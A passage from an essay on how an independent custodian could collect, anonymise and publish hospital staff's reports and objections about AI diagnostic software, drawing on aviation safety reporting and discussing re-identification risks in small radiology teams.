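Pilots sent NASA many more reports than they had sent the regulator, which is probably the best argument for an outside custodian. For AI oversight, the custodian should have no power to discipline the overseer and no financial interest in the software, which rules out the employer and the vendor. In the United States, a patient safety organization could be the custodian for hospitals.

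The usual worry about an outside custodian is that it is too remote to fix anything, like the team that couldn't act on UK border officers' correction requests. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", which appears to preserve human control but weakens it in practice. The paper argues that reviewers need organizational protection to exercise independent judgment, and that someone should check whether they can change outcomes. A custodian therefore needs the right to demand an answer from the hospital and the developer. It should also publish how many warnings it has received, how many led to a correction and how many are overdue, because otherwise complaints could be ignored without anyone outside noticing.

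The custodian's other job is to remove names before a developer uses the records for training. It should first ask its follow-up questions, check whether the objection was right, and count how many people made it. It can then remove the names and the patient's details, and give the developer the scan, the confirmed answer and a rough indication of how many people agreed. Colleagues may recognize a turn of phrase in free-text comments, so it's safer to pass on a rewritten summary. Another reason to check before the transfer is that a record's influence is difficult to remove once a model has learned from it.

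Removing names does little to hide who disagreed in a small team. If one radiologist covers the night shift, everybody knows who rejected a finding at 3 a.m. Totals can also reveal who disagreed. If five radiologists file 30 comments one month and only 12 the next, when one of them is on leave, colleagues can easily guess who writes most of them.

The custodian can withhold figures until at least, say, five people have contributed and no one person accounts for more than half. It can also combine small hospitals and report quarterly instead of monthly. These steps delay publication, which may be unacceptable when a fault is dangerous. In that case the custodian should immediately warn every hospital that uses the product, describing the fault but not where the report came from. The night radiologist's colleagues may still guess who made the report. Because a small hospital can't honestly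 promise that nobody will know, it should say so when it asks people to report, and rely more on a written promise not to punish them.
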